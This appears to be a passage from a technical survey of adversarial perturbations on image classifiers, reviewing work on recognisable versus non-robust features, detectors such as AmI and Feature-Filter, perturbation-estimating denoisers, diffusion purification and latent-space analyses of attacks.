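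Larger perturbations widened the gap. In a version without the noisy copies, increasing the perturbation size to 0.1 lowered accuracy to 11.3% with the object part, while accuracy with the background part levelled off at 61.4% to 66.9%.

However, this test counts everything inside the outline as recognisable, including any invisible pattern that lies on the object. Menn and colleagues chose this definition because recognisable features are hard to mark precisely, and on CIFAR-10 they found that perturbations for a dog mainly showed its face. A network that relies mainly on the object would be more sensitive to changes there, whatever the pattern looked like. Cutting the single-network perturbations in the same way would help to separate the two explanations, because they have the same location but no visible outline.

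A second control would be a plain negative of the object, faint enough to stay within the same budget. At 0.02, the negative would change the contrast only slightly and presumably wouldn't fool many networks. If the averaged perturbation fooled networks much more often than the plain negative did, most of its effect would have to come from something other than the outline people see.

### Visible or invisible features?

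Ilyas and colleagues explain attacks mainly through non-robust features, which can predict the label without being visible to people. Menn and colleagues don't rule this out, but they use recognisable features to explain several of the same results.

A perturbation made for one network can fool another, which is called transfer. This happens because networks learn similar features, whether or not people can recognise them. Averaging perturbations across networks can't settle whether those features are visible, because the average keeps everything the networks share and a person sees only the recognisable part.

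Another of Menn and colleagues' findings has the same problem. On the object part of the image, perturbations from different attack methods had cosine similarities of 0.13 to 0.31 when made for one network and 0.43 to 0.64 after averaging. They attribute the increase to masking, since every method has to weaken the same visible features, but shared invisible features would also increase the similarity.

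The accounts differ more on the relabelling experiment, in which a network trained on perturbed images with wrong labels learned to classify ordinary images. Menn and colleagues suggest, as a partial explanation, that the perturbations contain recognisable features of the new class, which the network learns. These features are too faint for a person to notice in any one image, but training on thousands of images could bring them out much as averaging does.

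If new networks learned from perturbations mainly because of features that people can recognise, they should learn more from an adversarially trained network's perturbations, which look more like real objects. Ilyas and colleagues found the opposite. With fixed targets, a new network trained on an ordinary network's perturbations learned a good deal about ordinary images, while one trained on a robust network's perturbations scored below chance. The comparison isn't perfectly clean, because a perturbation of the same size moves a robust network less far towards the new class. Still, the result is easier to explain with features that people cannot see.

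*On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations* (Park and colleagues, 2021) examines universal perturbations, each of which is a single pattern that fools a network on many images. Park and colleagues report that targeted universal perturbations are closer to human perception than ordinary adversarial perturbations, in that they have meaningful local parts and their effect does not depend on their exact position. But they contain much less of the signal from which a new network can learn to classify ordinary images.

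The two accounts also differ on why adversarial training makes a network's gradients easier to interpret. On one account, the network stops using features that people can't see. Menn and colleagues suggest instead that training shortens the gradient, which removes noise and spreads weight evenly over related pixels. For example, if two pixels always have the same value, the weights (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5) give the same score, but the second pair has half the squared length. A network trained to have short gradients will therefore respond to both pixels, so its perturbations show more of the object. Both effects could occur together.

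### Groups of pixels that act together

In *Interpreting Attributions and Interactions of Adversarial Attacks*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2021) group the pixels of a perturbation by how they combine to change the network's answer, then check whether the groups match visible parts of the image. Their method uses the Shapley value, a measure from game theory that gives each pixel its average contribution over all possible orders of adding the changed pixels to the image.

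Wang and colleagues merged neighbouring groups of pixels with strong interactions, positive or negative, step by step into larger components. The interaction between two pixels is the difference between their Shapley value as a pair and the sum of their separate values. Suppose an attack changes three pixels, and any two of the changes are enough to flip the answer. If the pixels are changed one at a time in random order, the second change flips the answer. Each pixel has a one-in-three chance of being second, so its Shapley value is 1/3. If two of the pixels are always changed together, they flip the answer without the third, so the pair has a value of 1. Their separate values add up to 2/3, so their interaction is 1/3.

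The components did not generally match anything a person would name. In a photograph of a girl, one of the five components covered her neck, hair and other regions with no obvious connection. So pixels that act together on the network need not form a recognisable part of the object, even if averaging over many networks reveals an outline.

Wang and colleagues also counted the components that lay mainly on the object. These made up 55.6% to 69.0% of components for ordinary networks and 78.6% to 90.4% for adversarially trained ones. The first range is hard to interpret because the photographs were cropped to the object, so many components would fall on it by chance. The difference between the two kinds of network is easier to interpret, since both were tested on the same kinds of photograph.

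These attacks were all targeted, but many components mainly lowered the true class's score instead of raising the target's. In ordinary networks, such components made up 44.0% to 62.8% of the total on bird photographs and 31.6% to 43.8% on a more varied collection. The shares were higher in adversarially trained networks for both collections. Masking and generation therefore seem to occur in the same attack, although this count measures changes in scores, not whether people can see the features.

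A further experiment separates where an attack changes the image from where the change matters. Wang and colleagues allowed the attack to alter only some regions and measured how large a perturbation it needed. They counted a region as important if being able to alter it made the necessary perturbation much smaller. In a portrait, an ℓ∞ attack spread its changes evenly over the whole picture, but the important regions were mostly on the face. The important regions were similar for ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks, with an average overlap of 0.68 to 0.76 on a scale from 0 to 1. The sizes of the two attacks' changes overlapped less, at 0.47 to 0.67. Each of these averages comes from only ten samples.

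### A detector based on eyes, noses and mouths

Face recognition is a convenient test for detectors built on recognisable features, because people agree on what the parts of a face are. In *Attacks Meet Interpretability*, Tao, Ma and colleagues (2018) assume that a network identifies an untampered face mostly from these parts, but misidentifies an adversarial face because of features that people can't interpret. Their detector, AmI, strengthens the neurons tied to facial parts, weakens the others and checks whether the network's answer changes.

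Tao and colleagues first find these neurons, which they call witnesses. To find the witnesses for the nose, they paste other people's noses into a photograph and record how much each neuron's output changes. Neurons whose output changes by more than the median for their layer are candidates. They then paste the original nose into photographs of other people. The output of a neuron that responds specifically to this nose should now stay about the same, so they keep only candidates whose change is no larger than the median. They repeat this for ten training images and take a majority vote.

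Neurons have to be tested in both directions because many that react to a new nose react to almost any change in the face, and many that stay constant when the nose is unchanged respond to very little. The combined test left fewer than 20 witnesses for any facial part in each layer, out of 64 to 4,096 neurons. When Tao and colleagues used only one direction, the detector wrongly flagged 20.41% or 30.61% of benign faces, depending on the direction, compared with 9.91% for the full method.

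The next step builds a second version of the network without retraining it. Let v be a neuron's output, and let μ and σ be the mean and standard deviation of the witnesses' outputs in its layer. A non-witness with an output above μ becomes

v′ = v · e^(−(v − μ)/(100σ))

so an output ten standard deviations above the witnesses' mean shrinks by about 10%. Witness outputs grow by a factor between 1.15 and 2.15, with larger outputs growing more. In some layers, the method also crops the edges of the non-witnesses' activation maps and stretches them back to their original size.

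Finally, the original network and the altered one both classify the input, and AmI flags it if they disagree. Tao and colleagues tested seven kinds of attack on VGG-Face, a widely used face-recognition network. Some made faint changes across the whole picture, and others added a visible patch or a pair of printed glasses. AmI detected 94% of the attacks on average. Feature squeezing, which compares the network's outputs before and after simplifying the image's colours and smoothing it, detected 55% and wrongly flagged 23.32% of benign faces.

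It is less clear whether the facial parts caused this result. Weakening the non-witnesses, together with the cropping, detected 94% to 97% of the patch attacks, while strengthening the witnesses alone detected only 8% to 19%. Nearly all neurons are non-witnesses, so the cropping affects almost everything in the layers where it applies. The method may therefore detect many of the attacks because adversarial answers are fragile under any small disturbance. Repeating the experiment with randomly chosen witnesses would test this.

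Tao and colleagues left out the witnesses for one facial part at a time. The detection rate mostly changed by less than five percentage points, but the share of benign faces wrongly flagged rose to between 18.08% and 27.41%. The witnesses seem more useful for keeping the answers to benign faces stable than for exposing attacks.

### Re-evaluations of AmI

Carlini (2019), in *Is AmI (Attacks Meet Interpretability) Robust to Adversarial Examples?*, found that AmI is not robust. Its detection rate fell to 0% against untargeted attacks, even when the attacks were not optimised against the detector, which is a grey-box failure in the terms used here.

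Ma, Ye and Mehnaz (2023), in *Attacks Meet Interpretability (AmI) Evaluation and Findings*, tried to reproduce the results of Tao and colleagues. With the published settings, they detected 19% to 66% of attacks in six tests for which the original paper had reported 85% to 98%. They matched the reported figures exactly only after changing the setting that controls how much the witnesses grow, and most of the attacks needed a different value. A deployed detector can't be tuned this way because the type of attack isn't known in advance.

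Ma and colleagues also confirmed Carlini's result using the published settings. After they changed the same setting again, AmI detected all the examples that had escaped it. They conclude that AmI can still work against his attack. They criticise him for counting only inputs that got past the detector, but the existence of such inputs is what matters for security.

The recovery is also incomplete evidence for the defence. Ma and colleagues didn't run a new attack against the retuned detector. They give no false alarm rate at the new values, although stronger changes to the network would probably alter its answers to more benign faces. They also found that the detector's performance varied with the operating system and the software used to run the network.

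These detection rates don't measure whether the altered network restores the right identity. As Ma and colleagues point out, the original and altered networks can disagree because the altered one is correct or because it makes a different mistake, and AmI counts both cases as detections. If an attack makes both networks give the same wrong answer, AmI misses it.

*Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation* (2025) describes AmI's premise as the idea that accurate predictions should rely on features people understand. The evidence on non-robust features makes it doubtful that ordinary networks work this way. If a network also uses features people can't see to classify benign images correctly, the presence of those features doesn't by itself show that an input is adversarial.

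### Removing what people do not need

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Feature-Filter*, apply a similar idea to the image itself. They call features "dominant" if people can understand them and "recessive" if only networks use them. They hypothesise that attacks add recessive features and hardly change dominant ones. Removing the recessive features should then change the network's answer to an adversarial image but not to a benign one.

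Feature-Filter approximates the division between features that people can recognise and those they cannot with the discrete cosine transform, which JPEG compression also uses. The transform represents an image as a sum of wave patterns, from broad changes in brightness to fine detail. Feature-Filter keeps the lowest fraction α of the frequencies in each direction, sets the rest to zero and turns the result back into an image. With α = 0.9, it keeps 81% of the coefficients. It flags the input as adversarial if the network gives the original and filtered images different labels.

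The filter also splits any perturbation into two parts that add up to it exactly. For a row of two pixels, the low-frequency part is their average and the high-frequency part is each pixel's difference from that average. A perturbation of (0.03, −0.01) is the sum of (0.01, 0.01) and (0.02, −0.02), and a filter with α = 0.5 would keep only the first part. Like the detector that uses low-variance principal components, a detector that uses this split does not need the benign original.

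Liu and colleagues tested the filter on 50 people, who labelled filtered versions of 30 benign photographs. They recognised 98.73% of the images at α = 0.9 and still recognised 96.53% at α = 0.6, which removes 64% of the coefficients. People evidently don't need most fine detail to recognise an image. However, what remains in the image is not necessarily all dominant, because a faint, broad change in brightness would pass through the filter and can also escape notice.

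The detector was tested against only one attack, a method by Carlini and Wagner that looks for a successful perturbation of small ℓ2 length. The test used 500 adversarial images from CIFAR-10 and 50 from ImageNet.

| α | CIFAR-10: attacks detected | CIFAR-10: benign images passed | ImageNet: attacks detected | ImageNet: benign images passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 97.0% | 98.8% | 72.0% | 100% |
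| 0.90 | 98.2% | 97.0% | 84.0% | 100% |
| 0.70 | 98.2% | 89.2% | 100% | 98.0% |
| 0.50 | 96.2% | 66.0% | 100% | 90.0% |

The best value of α differs between the datasets. At α = 0.9, the detector works well on CIFAR-10 but misses 16% of the attacks on ImageNet. At α = 0.7, it catches all 50 ImageNet attacks but wrongly flags more than 10% of the benign CIFAR-10 images.

These results could occur even if attacks didn't consist mainly of fine detail. If a perturbation were spread evenly over all frequencies, the filter at α = 0.9 would remove 19% of its squared length. But an attack that searches for a small perturbation tends to stop just across the decision boundary, so removing a fifth of its effect could undo the change of label. Rotating the image by 10 degrees, which keeps most of the fine detail, also detected 93.33% of the CIFAR-10 attacks, though it passed 85.50% of benign images.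 An existing smoothing method had an AUC of 95.76%, compared with 96.23% for Feature-Filter. An attack that went further past the boundary would test the hypothesis better.

The detector raises more false alarms on ordinary noise than one would expect from the table. Liu and colleagues added three kinds of random noise to ImageNet photographs and kept the images whose label did not change. With α = 0.7, the network gave the filtered version the same top label in only 71.78% to 78.38% of cases, so the detector would flag more than a fifth of these harmless images. Agreement rises to between 87.92% and 93.21% when the comparison uses the network's five most likely labels, but the detector compares only the top one.

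The 2021 paper reports no test against an attacker who knew about the filter, so its detection rates are grey-box results. The detector will also usually miss a perturbation that contains only frequencies the filter keeps, because filtering removes none of it and the two labels will usually agree. Such a perturbation might have to be larger to fool the network, and a person might then notice it, but Liu and colleagues did not measure how much larger.

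## Estimating the perturbation and removing it

Feature-Filter removes the same frequencies from every image. A defender could instead estimate what the attacker added to each image and subtract it. Since x′ alone does not determine x and δ, the estimate requires outside knowledge of what either benign images or attacks look like.

Estimating either the benign image x or the perturbation δ also gives an estimate of the other. If x̂ is the estimated benign image, then δ̂ = x′ − x̂ is the estimated perturbation. The two estimates have errors of equal size and opposite sign, because x̂ − x = δ − δ̂, so any part of δ missing from δ̂ remains in x̂.

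### Why a small pixel error is not enough

In the earlier linear example, w = (0.6, 0.8) and δ = (−0.9, 0.1). If a defender removes exactly the irrelevant component, the resulting input is 0.46 from the original but still misclassified. Removing exactly the relevant component instead gives an input that is classified correctly, even though it is farther from the original, at 0.78.

The difference in effect between a random error and an equally large error along the gradient grows with the number of dimensions. Under the linear approximation, only the part of a remaining error that lies along the gradient changes the network's score. For an error in a random direction on a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 dimensions, that part is typically only 1/55 of the error's length. A random error of length 1 therefore changes the score about as much as an error of length 0.018 along the gradient. Training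 a denoiser only to reduce pixel error does little to make it remove the second error, although attacks largely target the gradient direction.

### A denoiser that has to preserve predictions

Gong, Yao and colleagues (2022), in *Reverse Engineering of Imperceptible Adversarial Image Perturbations*, trained a denoising network D on pairs of attacked and benign ImageNet photographs. Its output D(x′) is the estimated benign image. They also construct an estimated adversarial image by adding the estimated perturbation to the true benign image:

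x̂′ = x + (x′ − D(x′))

Training minimises

pixel error of D(x′) + λ · [disagreement between f(D(x′)) and f(x) + disagreement between f(x̂′) and f(x′)]

where f is a fixed classifier and λ is 0.025. The two disagreement terms penalise D if the classifier treats an estimated image differently from the true one. During training, the method also crops the images and pastes in patches from others, so that D does not rely on the exact layout of its examples.

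The disagreement terms amount to the component test. The denoiser D splits δ into a part it removes and a part it leaves. A part is relevant if it affects the model's decision. The estimated benign image is x plus the part D leaves, which should not change the model's answer. The estimated adversarial image is x plus the part D removes, which should produce the attack's wrong answer. Only training and evaluation need the true x, so a deployed system can run D on x′ alone.

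Gong and colleagues compared three denoisers on 28,000 images from three attacks on five networks. Pixel error is the average ℓ2 distance between the denoised image D(x′) and the benign image x. Benign agreement is the share of estimated benign images that get the same label as the true benign images, and adversarial agreement is the same share for estimated adversarial images. Denoised smoothing, an older method, trains for benign agreement but not for adversarial agreement.

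| | Plain denoising | Denoised smoothing | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel error | 9.32 | 19.19 | 13.04 |
| Benign agreement | 42.80% | 86.64% | 85.71% |
| Adversarial agreement | 71.97% | 72.47% | 80.43% |

Plain denoising has the smallest pixel error, but the part of the perturbation it leaves behind still changes the network's answer on 57.20% of images. The part it removes reproduces the wrong answer on 71.97%. If all the attacks in the test set succeeded, then on at least 29% of images either part alone was enough to change the answer.

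The contrast is even sharper on CIFAR-10 images under PGD with a budget of 8/255, which the denoisers had not seen in training. Plain denoising had a lower pixel error than the full method (0.94 compared with 1.52), but its benign agreement was only 9.90%, compared with 71.80% for the full method.

The prediction terms account for most of the improvement. With the crops and patches but without those terms, benign agreement on the main test was 47.61%. When Gong and colleagues replaced the classifier f with an adversarially trained network, pixel error fell to 10.09, but benign agreement also fell, to 57.88%. They attribute the drop in agreement to the robust network's lower accuracy. Another possible reason is that a robust network responds only weakly to the directions that ordinary attacks use, so the prediction terms hardly penalise D for leaving errors there.

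### Agreement about where the evidence is

Two images can get the same label for different reasons, so Gong and colleagues also compare attributions. They use GradCAM, which produces a heat map of the image regions that support a given label. In one example, an attack made a network label a photograph of a ptarmigan, a kind of grouse, as a shower curtain. One can produce heat maps for both labels on the benign and adversarial images, then check whether the estimated images give the same four maps.

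The score for each pair of maps is the area they share divided by the area that at least one of them covers. Over the test set, the full method's scores cluster at higher values than those of the other two denoisers. Producing maps that overlap is a looser requirement than recovering δ, because very different perturbations can shift a network's attention to the same region.

### Unfamiliar attacks and informed attackers

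The denoiser does not rely on x′ being close to the decision boundary. Its training set includes PGD attacks with budgets from 1/255 to almost 40/255, so it contains examples both near the boundary and far beyond it.

The denoiser also worked against some attacks it was not trained on. Benign agreement was 94.58% under AutoAttack, although plain denoising already reached 84.69%. Against an attack that moves brightness between nearby pixels, benign agreement was 97.50% but adversarial agreement was only 37.50%. The denoiser disrupted these attacks without estimating them well enough to reproduce their effect. When an attack is easy to disrupt, high benign agreement is therefore weak evidence that the estimate is accurate.

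In another test, a third of the images were adversarial, a third had random noise and a third were untouched. Denoising all of them raised the classifier's accuracy from 63.08% to 89.11%, so the method can run without a detector to identify adversarial images first.

A white-box attacker defeats the denoiser most of the time. When PGD optimised against the denoiser and classifier together, with a large perturbation budget of 20/255, benign agreement fell to 36.29%. Plain denoising, without the prediction terms, reached 33.20%, so those terms added only about three points against this attacker.

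### Recognising the attack by its pattern

In *Detecting and Recovering Adversarial Examples from Extracting Non-robust and Highly Predictive Adversarial*, Dong, Gao and colleagues (2022) estimate δ directly. Their extractor G is a U-Net, a network that compresses an image and then expands it to its original size, passing fine detail from the compressing layers to the expanding ones. G learns to output the true perturbation for an attacked image and zero for a benign one. A second training term requires the classifier to classify x′ − G(x′) correctly.

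A small detector uses the output of G to classify the input as adversarial or not, and subtracting that output from the input gives the recovered image. The detector does not query the classifier under attack, but training the extractor requires that classifier.

The method relies on perturbations from one type of attack looking alike, even when the attacker targeted different networks. It makes no assumption about the distance to the boundary. Dong and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 by training on a single attack at a time. The table gives detection accuracy on balanced sets, where random guessing would be 50% accurate, and the ranges cover three networks. The DeepFool attack repeatedly steps towards the nearest decision boundary.

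| Trained on | Tested on PGD | Tested on Carlini and Wagner's attack | Tested on DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 93.5–100% | 92.5–99.8% | 51.1–55.0% |
| Carlini and Wagner's attack | 50.0% | 100% | 50.0% |
| DeepFool | 49.8–50.1% | 49.8–50.3% | 89.3–89.9% |

The pattern carries over from one network to another, but from one attack to another in only one case out of six. (Two of the three detectors behind the last row have identical figures in every column, which suggests a copying error.) Training on all three attacks together gave an accuracy of at least 99.95% on ImageNet, but that test used larger perturbations and the same three attacks as the training.

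Recovery was less complete. On CIFAR-10, the attacks reduced the accuracy of three networks from 66–79% to 18–19%, and subtracting the estimated perturbation brought it back to 57–68%. On ImageNet, accuracy after recovery was 51–54%, compared with 60–67% before the attack. No attacker in these tests optimised against the extractor. An attacker who did could presumably avoid the familiar patterns, since even switching to another standard attack often evades the single-attack detectors.

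### Attacking the input again

A defender can also try to push an adversarial input back across the decision boundary with a second attack. Gong and colleagues tested this under conditions that favour the defender, who knows the true label, the network and the attacker's budget. Running PGD towards the true label for 20 steps restored the network's original answer on 99.80% of images, but it did not undo the first attack. The images moved further from their benign originals, from an average distance of 20.60 to 27.53. Adding the perturbation estimated this way to the benign images reproduced the wrong answer only 4.80% of the time, compared with 97.40% for the perturbation estimated by their denoiser.

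Morimoto, Morita and Ono (2026), in *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities*, try to recover only the correct label, which they do not need to know in advance. Their method uses the gradient to move the input in the direction that lowers the network's confidence in its current answer. When the answer changes, the method takes the new answer as correct.

In the linear example, the attacked input (0.1, 1.1) has a score of −0.06. A step of slightly more than 0.06 along w makes the score positive and restores "yes". The corrected input, about (0.136, 1.148), is still far from the benign original at (1, 1), because the step removes just enough of the relevant component to change the decision and none of the irrelevant component.

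Any change of answer corrects the error when there are only two classes, but with more, the method works only if the correct class is the first one the input enters. Morimoto and colleagues argue that this is likely if the attacker used the smallest perturbation that works, because the adversarial input then lies just past the boundary of its original class and a tiny movement along −δ returns it to that class. Their derivation also treats the network as linear near that point and assumes that all classes except the current and original ones have low scores. Of the methods in this section, this one depends most on the input being close to the boundary.

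The assumption held for untargeted attacks. The method corrected more than 90% of images for each of seven attacks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The second perturbation, which makes the correction, was usually very small. Against a many-step version of the fast gradient sign method on CIFAR-10, its average length was 0.0008, compared with 0.270 for the attack perturbation.

The correction can restore an image's label without resembling the reverse of the attack. One of the seven attacks changes a few pixels at a time and uses only the network's output probabilities. For this attack on CIFAR-10, the correction's cosine similarity to −δ was between 0.001 and 0.008, so the two directions were practically unrelated, but the method still restored the label of 91% of the images.

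Targeted attacks are harder to correct because they can push the input deep into a class that doesn't border the original one. On CIFAR-10, the method corrected 95.7% of images when the one-step sign attack targeted the network's second choice, 27.0% when it targeted the third, and 12.2% when it targeted the fifth. The size of the perturbation explains much of this drop. For the fifth choice, the one-step attack's perturbations had an average length of 9.18. The many-step version's averaged only 0.44, and the method corrected 85.6% of the images it produced.

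A simpler rule would be to answer with the network's second choice. Just past a boundary, the second choice is normally the class on the other side, so this rule should work in much the same cases without a second attack. Morimoto and colleagues do not compare their method with this rule, so it is unclear how much the gradient step adds.

The method also needs a reliable detector, because it changes the answer for any input it receives, even a benign one. Morimoto and colleagues paired it with a detector that flags inputs whose label changes unusually easily under attack. On CIFAR-10, one such system was 90.4% accurate on attacked images and 85.7% on benign ones. A version with fewer false alarms was 96.4% accurate on benign images but only 74.5% on attacked ones. Morimoto and colleagues did not run a white-box test, but an attacker could evade both stages by pushing an image further past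 the boundary than necessary. The results for the one-step attack suggest that this requires no knowledge of the defence.

### Adding noise and then denoising

Diffusion purification adds random noise to the input, then uses a diffusion model to remove the noise, without trying to identify the attack. A diffusion model is a network trained to denoise benign images at many noise levels. It can generate new images by starting from pure noise and denoising in small steps, but in purification it starts from the noised input.

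Let p_σ(y) be the probability density of benign images after adding noise of standard deviation σ. The best guess of the benign image behind a noisy image y, in terms of average squared error, is

y + σ² ∇ log p_σ(y)

The second term moves y towards images that are more probable under the benign data. The model keeps whatever is common in benign images and replaces the rest, much like a projection onto the manifold. Neither adding noise nor denoising involves the classifier's decision. The noise has the same strength in every direction, and the denoiser is as likely to discard a relevant part of δ as an irrelevant one. This distinguishes the method from deleting the directions to which a network is sensitive, and from classifying the reconstruction G(x′) of a CD-VAE, which is trained with class labels.

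The noise level involves a trade-off, which Nguyen, Ta and colleagues (2026), in *NADD*, illustrate with data that cluster around two values. Suppose benign inputs of one class equal 1, those of the other equal −1, and both classes are equally common. An attacker moves an input from 1 to 0.7. Purification adds noise and then carries positive values to 1 and negative values to −1. The chance of ending in the wrong class is:

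| Standard deviation of the noise | Benign input at 1 | Attacked input at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 15.9% | 24.2% |
| 10 | 46.0% | 47.2% |

At the lowest noise level, purification nearly always removes the attack. More noise makes benign and attacked inputs harder to tell apart, which is the usual theoretical argument for the method. But it also makes the two classes harder to tell apart, and at the highest level classification is little better than chance. Low noise works well here because the example has only one direction. In a real image, too little noise can leave the perturbation largely intact.

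### Using more noise without losing the class

Nguyen and colleagues try to avoid the trade-off by adding a lot of noise and then steering the denoising back towards the input. At each early denoising step, they mix the model's update with a pull towards a target image. The target lies in a random direction from the input, at a distance between a set minimum and maximum. The maximum keeps the result close enough to preserve the class, and the minimum is meant to prevent an exact copy of the attacked image.

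This pull brings back some of the perturbation, because it steers towards x′, the only input available. The method therefore switches the pull off for the last steps, since accuracy under attack falls almost to zero if it stays on until the end. Switching it off earlier removes more of the attack but lowers accuracy on benign images. The trade-off now depends on when the pull is switched off rather than on the amount of noise. Raising the initial noise hardly affected benign accuracy in the tests, which fits this reading.

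Nguyen and colleagues also offer a proof that the steered image stays near the input x′ with high probability. The proof bounds the total length of the added noise using an inequality that holds for a single number. Noise spread over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image is far longer than this bound, so the guarantee does not follow as stated. Even staying near x′ would not guarantee the correct label, since x′ itself is misclassified.

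### Accuracy against attackers who know the purifier

Random noise makes a purifier harder to attack because the gradient changes from run to run, but a white-box attacker can average the gradient over many runs. Nguyen and colleagues tested their method on CIFAR-10 against PGD, with 200 steps and 20 random runs per step, and separately against AutoAttack. They used an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 and the same classifier architecture throughout. The adversarially trained network had the highest accuracy under attack in their comparison.

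| Defence | Benign | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| *NADD* | 90.22% | 59.52% | 71.09% |
| Earlier purifier, eight rounds | 90.16% | 55.82% | 70.47% |
| Adversarial training | 87.51% | 66.01% | 63.38% |

AutoAttack is normally the stronger test, and it lowers the adversarially trained network's accuracy further than PGD. For both purifiers, however, PGD lowers accuracy further, by more than 11 points. AutoAttack is evidently less effective against their randomness, so the PGD figures are the better guide. Under the more damaging attack for each defence, adversarial training keeps 63.38% accuracy and *NADD* keeps 59.52%.

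On ImageNet, with a budget of 4/255, *NADD* kept 44.23% accuracy under AutoAttack and 76.23% on benign images. The earlier purifier kept 42.15% under attack. The CIFAR-10 results suggest that both ImageNet figures under attack may be too high. The two-point lead is also smaller than the standard error, which is about 2.2 points for a sample of 512 images. The gain in speed is clearer, since *NADD* took 1.08 seconds per image and the earlier purifier took 46.98.

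Averaging over random runs is not the strongest possible attack. In *PurSAMERE*, Hoang, Krumscheid and colleagues (2026) consider an attacker who also knows which random numbers the purifier will use. This attacker needs only a perturbation that survives one particular run, rather than most runs. They cite earlier tests in which randomised purifiers lost most of their accuracy to such attacks. They concede that the setting may be less practical, and a defender who draws fresh random numbers for every input would not normally face such an attacker. However, the setting gives a lower bound on accuracy that doesn't depend on lucky random draws.

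Their own purifier uses fixed noise samples, so it always treats the same input the same way. It searches within a set distance of the input x′ for an image that a denoiser reproduces well. For each candidate image x, it adds noise, denoises the result and measures the squared distance back to x, averaged over the noise samples. This average tends to be low for images near a peak in the density of benign data. The search also favours candidates whose neighbours have low averages, because an isolated low point may be an error in the learned model.

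Hoang and colleagues report higher accuracy than earlier purifiers when the attacker knows everything, including the noise samples. Their method assumes that classifiers are more reliable near such peaks and that a suitable peak lies within the search distance. It does not check which class the peak belongs to. If an attack has moved the input closer to a peak of another class, the search can settle there, and purification then reinforces the wrong answer.

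## Features inside the network

A purifier works on the image before the classifier sees it. One can also follow the perturbation into the classifier and describe it by what it changes there. If f_L(x) stands for the activations of layer L on input x, the latent perturbation is

δ_L = f_L(x + δ) − f_L(x)

Because of the ReLUs, δ_L depends on x as well as on δ, so computing it requires the benign original. We can write δ_L as a sum of directions and test which of them change the network's decision.

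### How many directions an attack uses

*The Anatomy of Adversarial Attacks* (Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues, 2024) measured how attacks change the activations inside five ImageNet networks. The researchers took 50 photographs from each of eight classes and altered each one to make the networks predict the other seven classes, with PGD, with a close variant of it, and with Carlini and Wagner's attack. They also pasted in visible patches that push networks towards predicting "banana". The attacks changed the activations more with every layer. In the last layers of two networks, the cosine similarity between benign and attacked activations fell to nearly 0.2 under PGD.

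A convolutional layer's activations form a grid of positions, with one number per channel at each position. Mikriukov and colleagues applied PCA to the latent perturbations at these positions. The detectors described earlier used PCA to find directions in which benign images vary, but here the components are directions in which the attack's own effect varies. The table gives the share of components needed to cover 50% and 90% of that variance in a late layer:

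| Network | Channels | PGD, 50% | PGD, 90% | Carlini and Wagner, 50% | Carlini and Wagner, 90% | Patch, 50% | Patch, 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 512 | 8.6% | 53.3% | 6.5% | 47.4% | 0.4% | 19.6% |
| SqueezeNet | 512 | 8.9% | 53.3% | 9.4% | 53.9% | 0.9% | 25.8% |
| MobileNet | 960 | 3.8% | 35.7% | 2.3% | 26.5% | 0.7% | 17.9% |
| ResNet18 | 512 | 11.5% | 58.3% | 10.4% | 52.8% | 1.1% | 32.1% |
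| ResNet50 | 2,048 | 2.7% | 23.7% | 1.3% | 12.1% | 0.3% | 7.6% |

Under PGD, about 36 to 59 components covered half of the variance of the change in each network, regardless of the number of channels. If the change were spread evenly, this would take half of the components. The rest of the change is spread more thinly. In ResNet18, covering 90% of the variance took about 300 of the 512 components.

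Mikriukov and colleagues conclude that attacks are built from a few meaningful directions. However, benign activations are usually concentrated in a few directions too, so the pattern may come from the layer rather than the attack. Running the same analysis on random noise would help settle this. PCA also subtracts the average before finding directions, so it would miss any shift in activations that was identical for every image.

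### Testing components one at a time

Variance doesn't show which components matter to the decision, so Mikriukov and colleagues also tested components inside the network. For each attack, they extracted three directions using non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), which approximates the increases in δ_L as a sum of directions without negative entries. They added growing amounts of δ_L's component along one direction to the benign activations, then ran the remaining layers to get the network's output.

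In the cases shown, at least one of the three components, usually one of the two most prominent, raised the network's confidence in the target class and lowered its confidence in the original one. The effect grew more slowly than with the whole latent perturbation. Another component usually raised confidence in the original class. A latent perturbation can therefore contain parts that work against the attack, and dividing it only into relevant and irrelevant parts would hide this.

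This is stronger evidence than the PCA shares because it comes from intervening on the activations. It doesn't show that an attacker could use one component alone, since there may be no small change to the pixels that produces exactly that change in the layer.

The components also depended mainly on the target class. For ResNet50, Mikriukov and colleagues compared 63 components from attacks towards "taxi", three for each combination of seven original classes and three attack methods. They found two groups of about 20 components, and within each group the components pointed in similar directions. Both groups included components from attacks on vehicles, animals and fruit. But NMF kept only the increases in δ_L, so the components left out any features of the original class that the attack had weakened. This may make attacks on different original classes look more alike than they are.

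### Superposition and interference

Whether a latent perturbation divides neatly into features depends on how the network stores them. In a common simplified picture, the activations h of a layer are a weighted sum of feature directions,

h = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + a₃v₃ + …

where v_i is a direction of length 1 and a_i measures how strongly feature i is present. A layer with d dimensions has room for at most d perpendicular directions. Networks appear to store many more features than that by letting the directions overlap, an arrangement called superposition. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, give the example of a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, which computes scores for 1,000 classes from 512 numbers.

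Overlap has a cost. To find out whether feature j is present, later layers can measure how far h extends along v_j:

v_j·h = a_j + Σ_{i≠j} a_i (v_j·v_i)

The sum is interference from other features, and it is usually small on benign inputs because most features are absent from any one image. The network can also learn a negative bias that cancels small readings, as Gorton and Lewis explain in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025).

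Suppose a target feature overlaps by 0.1 with each of 50 other features, and the network treats the target as present when its reading is above 0.3. In a benign image without the target, two of the 50 features may be present at full strength. They add 2 × 0.1 = 0.2 to the reading, which stays below the threshold. An attacker who instead raises all 50 features by 0.1 each adds 50 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.5, so the network treats the target as present although it is still absent. If no feature may change by more than 0.1, raising the target directly would add only 0.1.

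Applying the component test to one feature at a time would make all 50 features look irrelevant, although any 31 of the changes together are enough to cross the threshold. Making only one change raises the reading to 0.01, and leaving one out lowers it from 0.5 to 0.49, so neither changes the answer.

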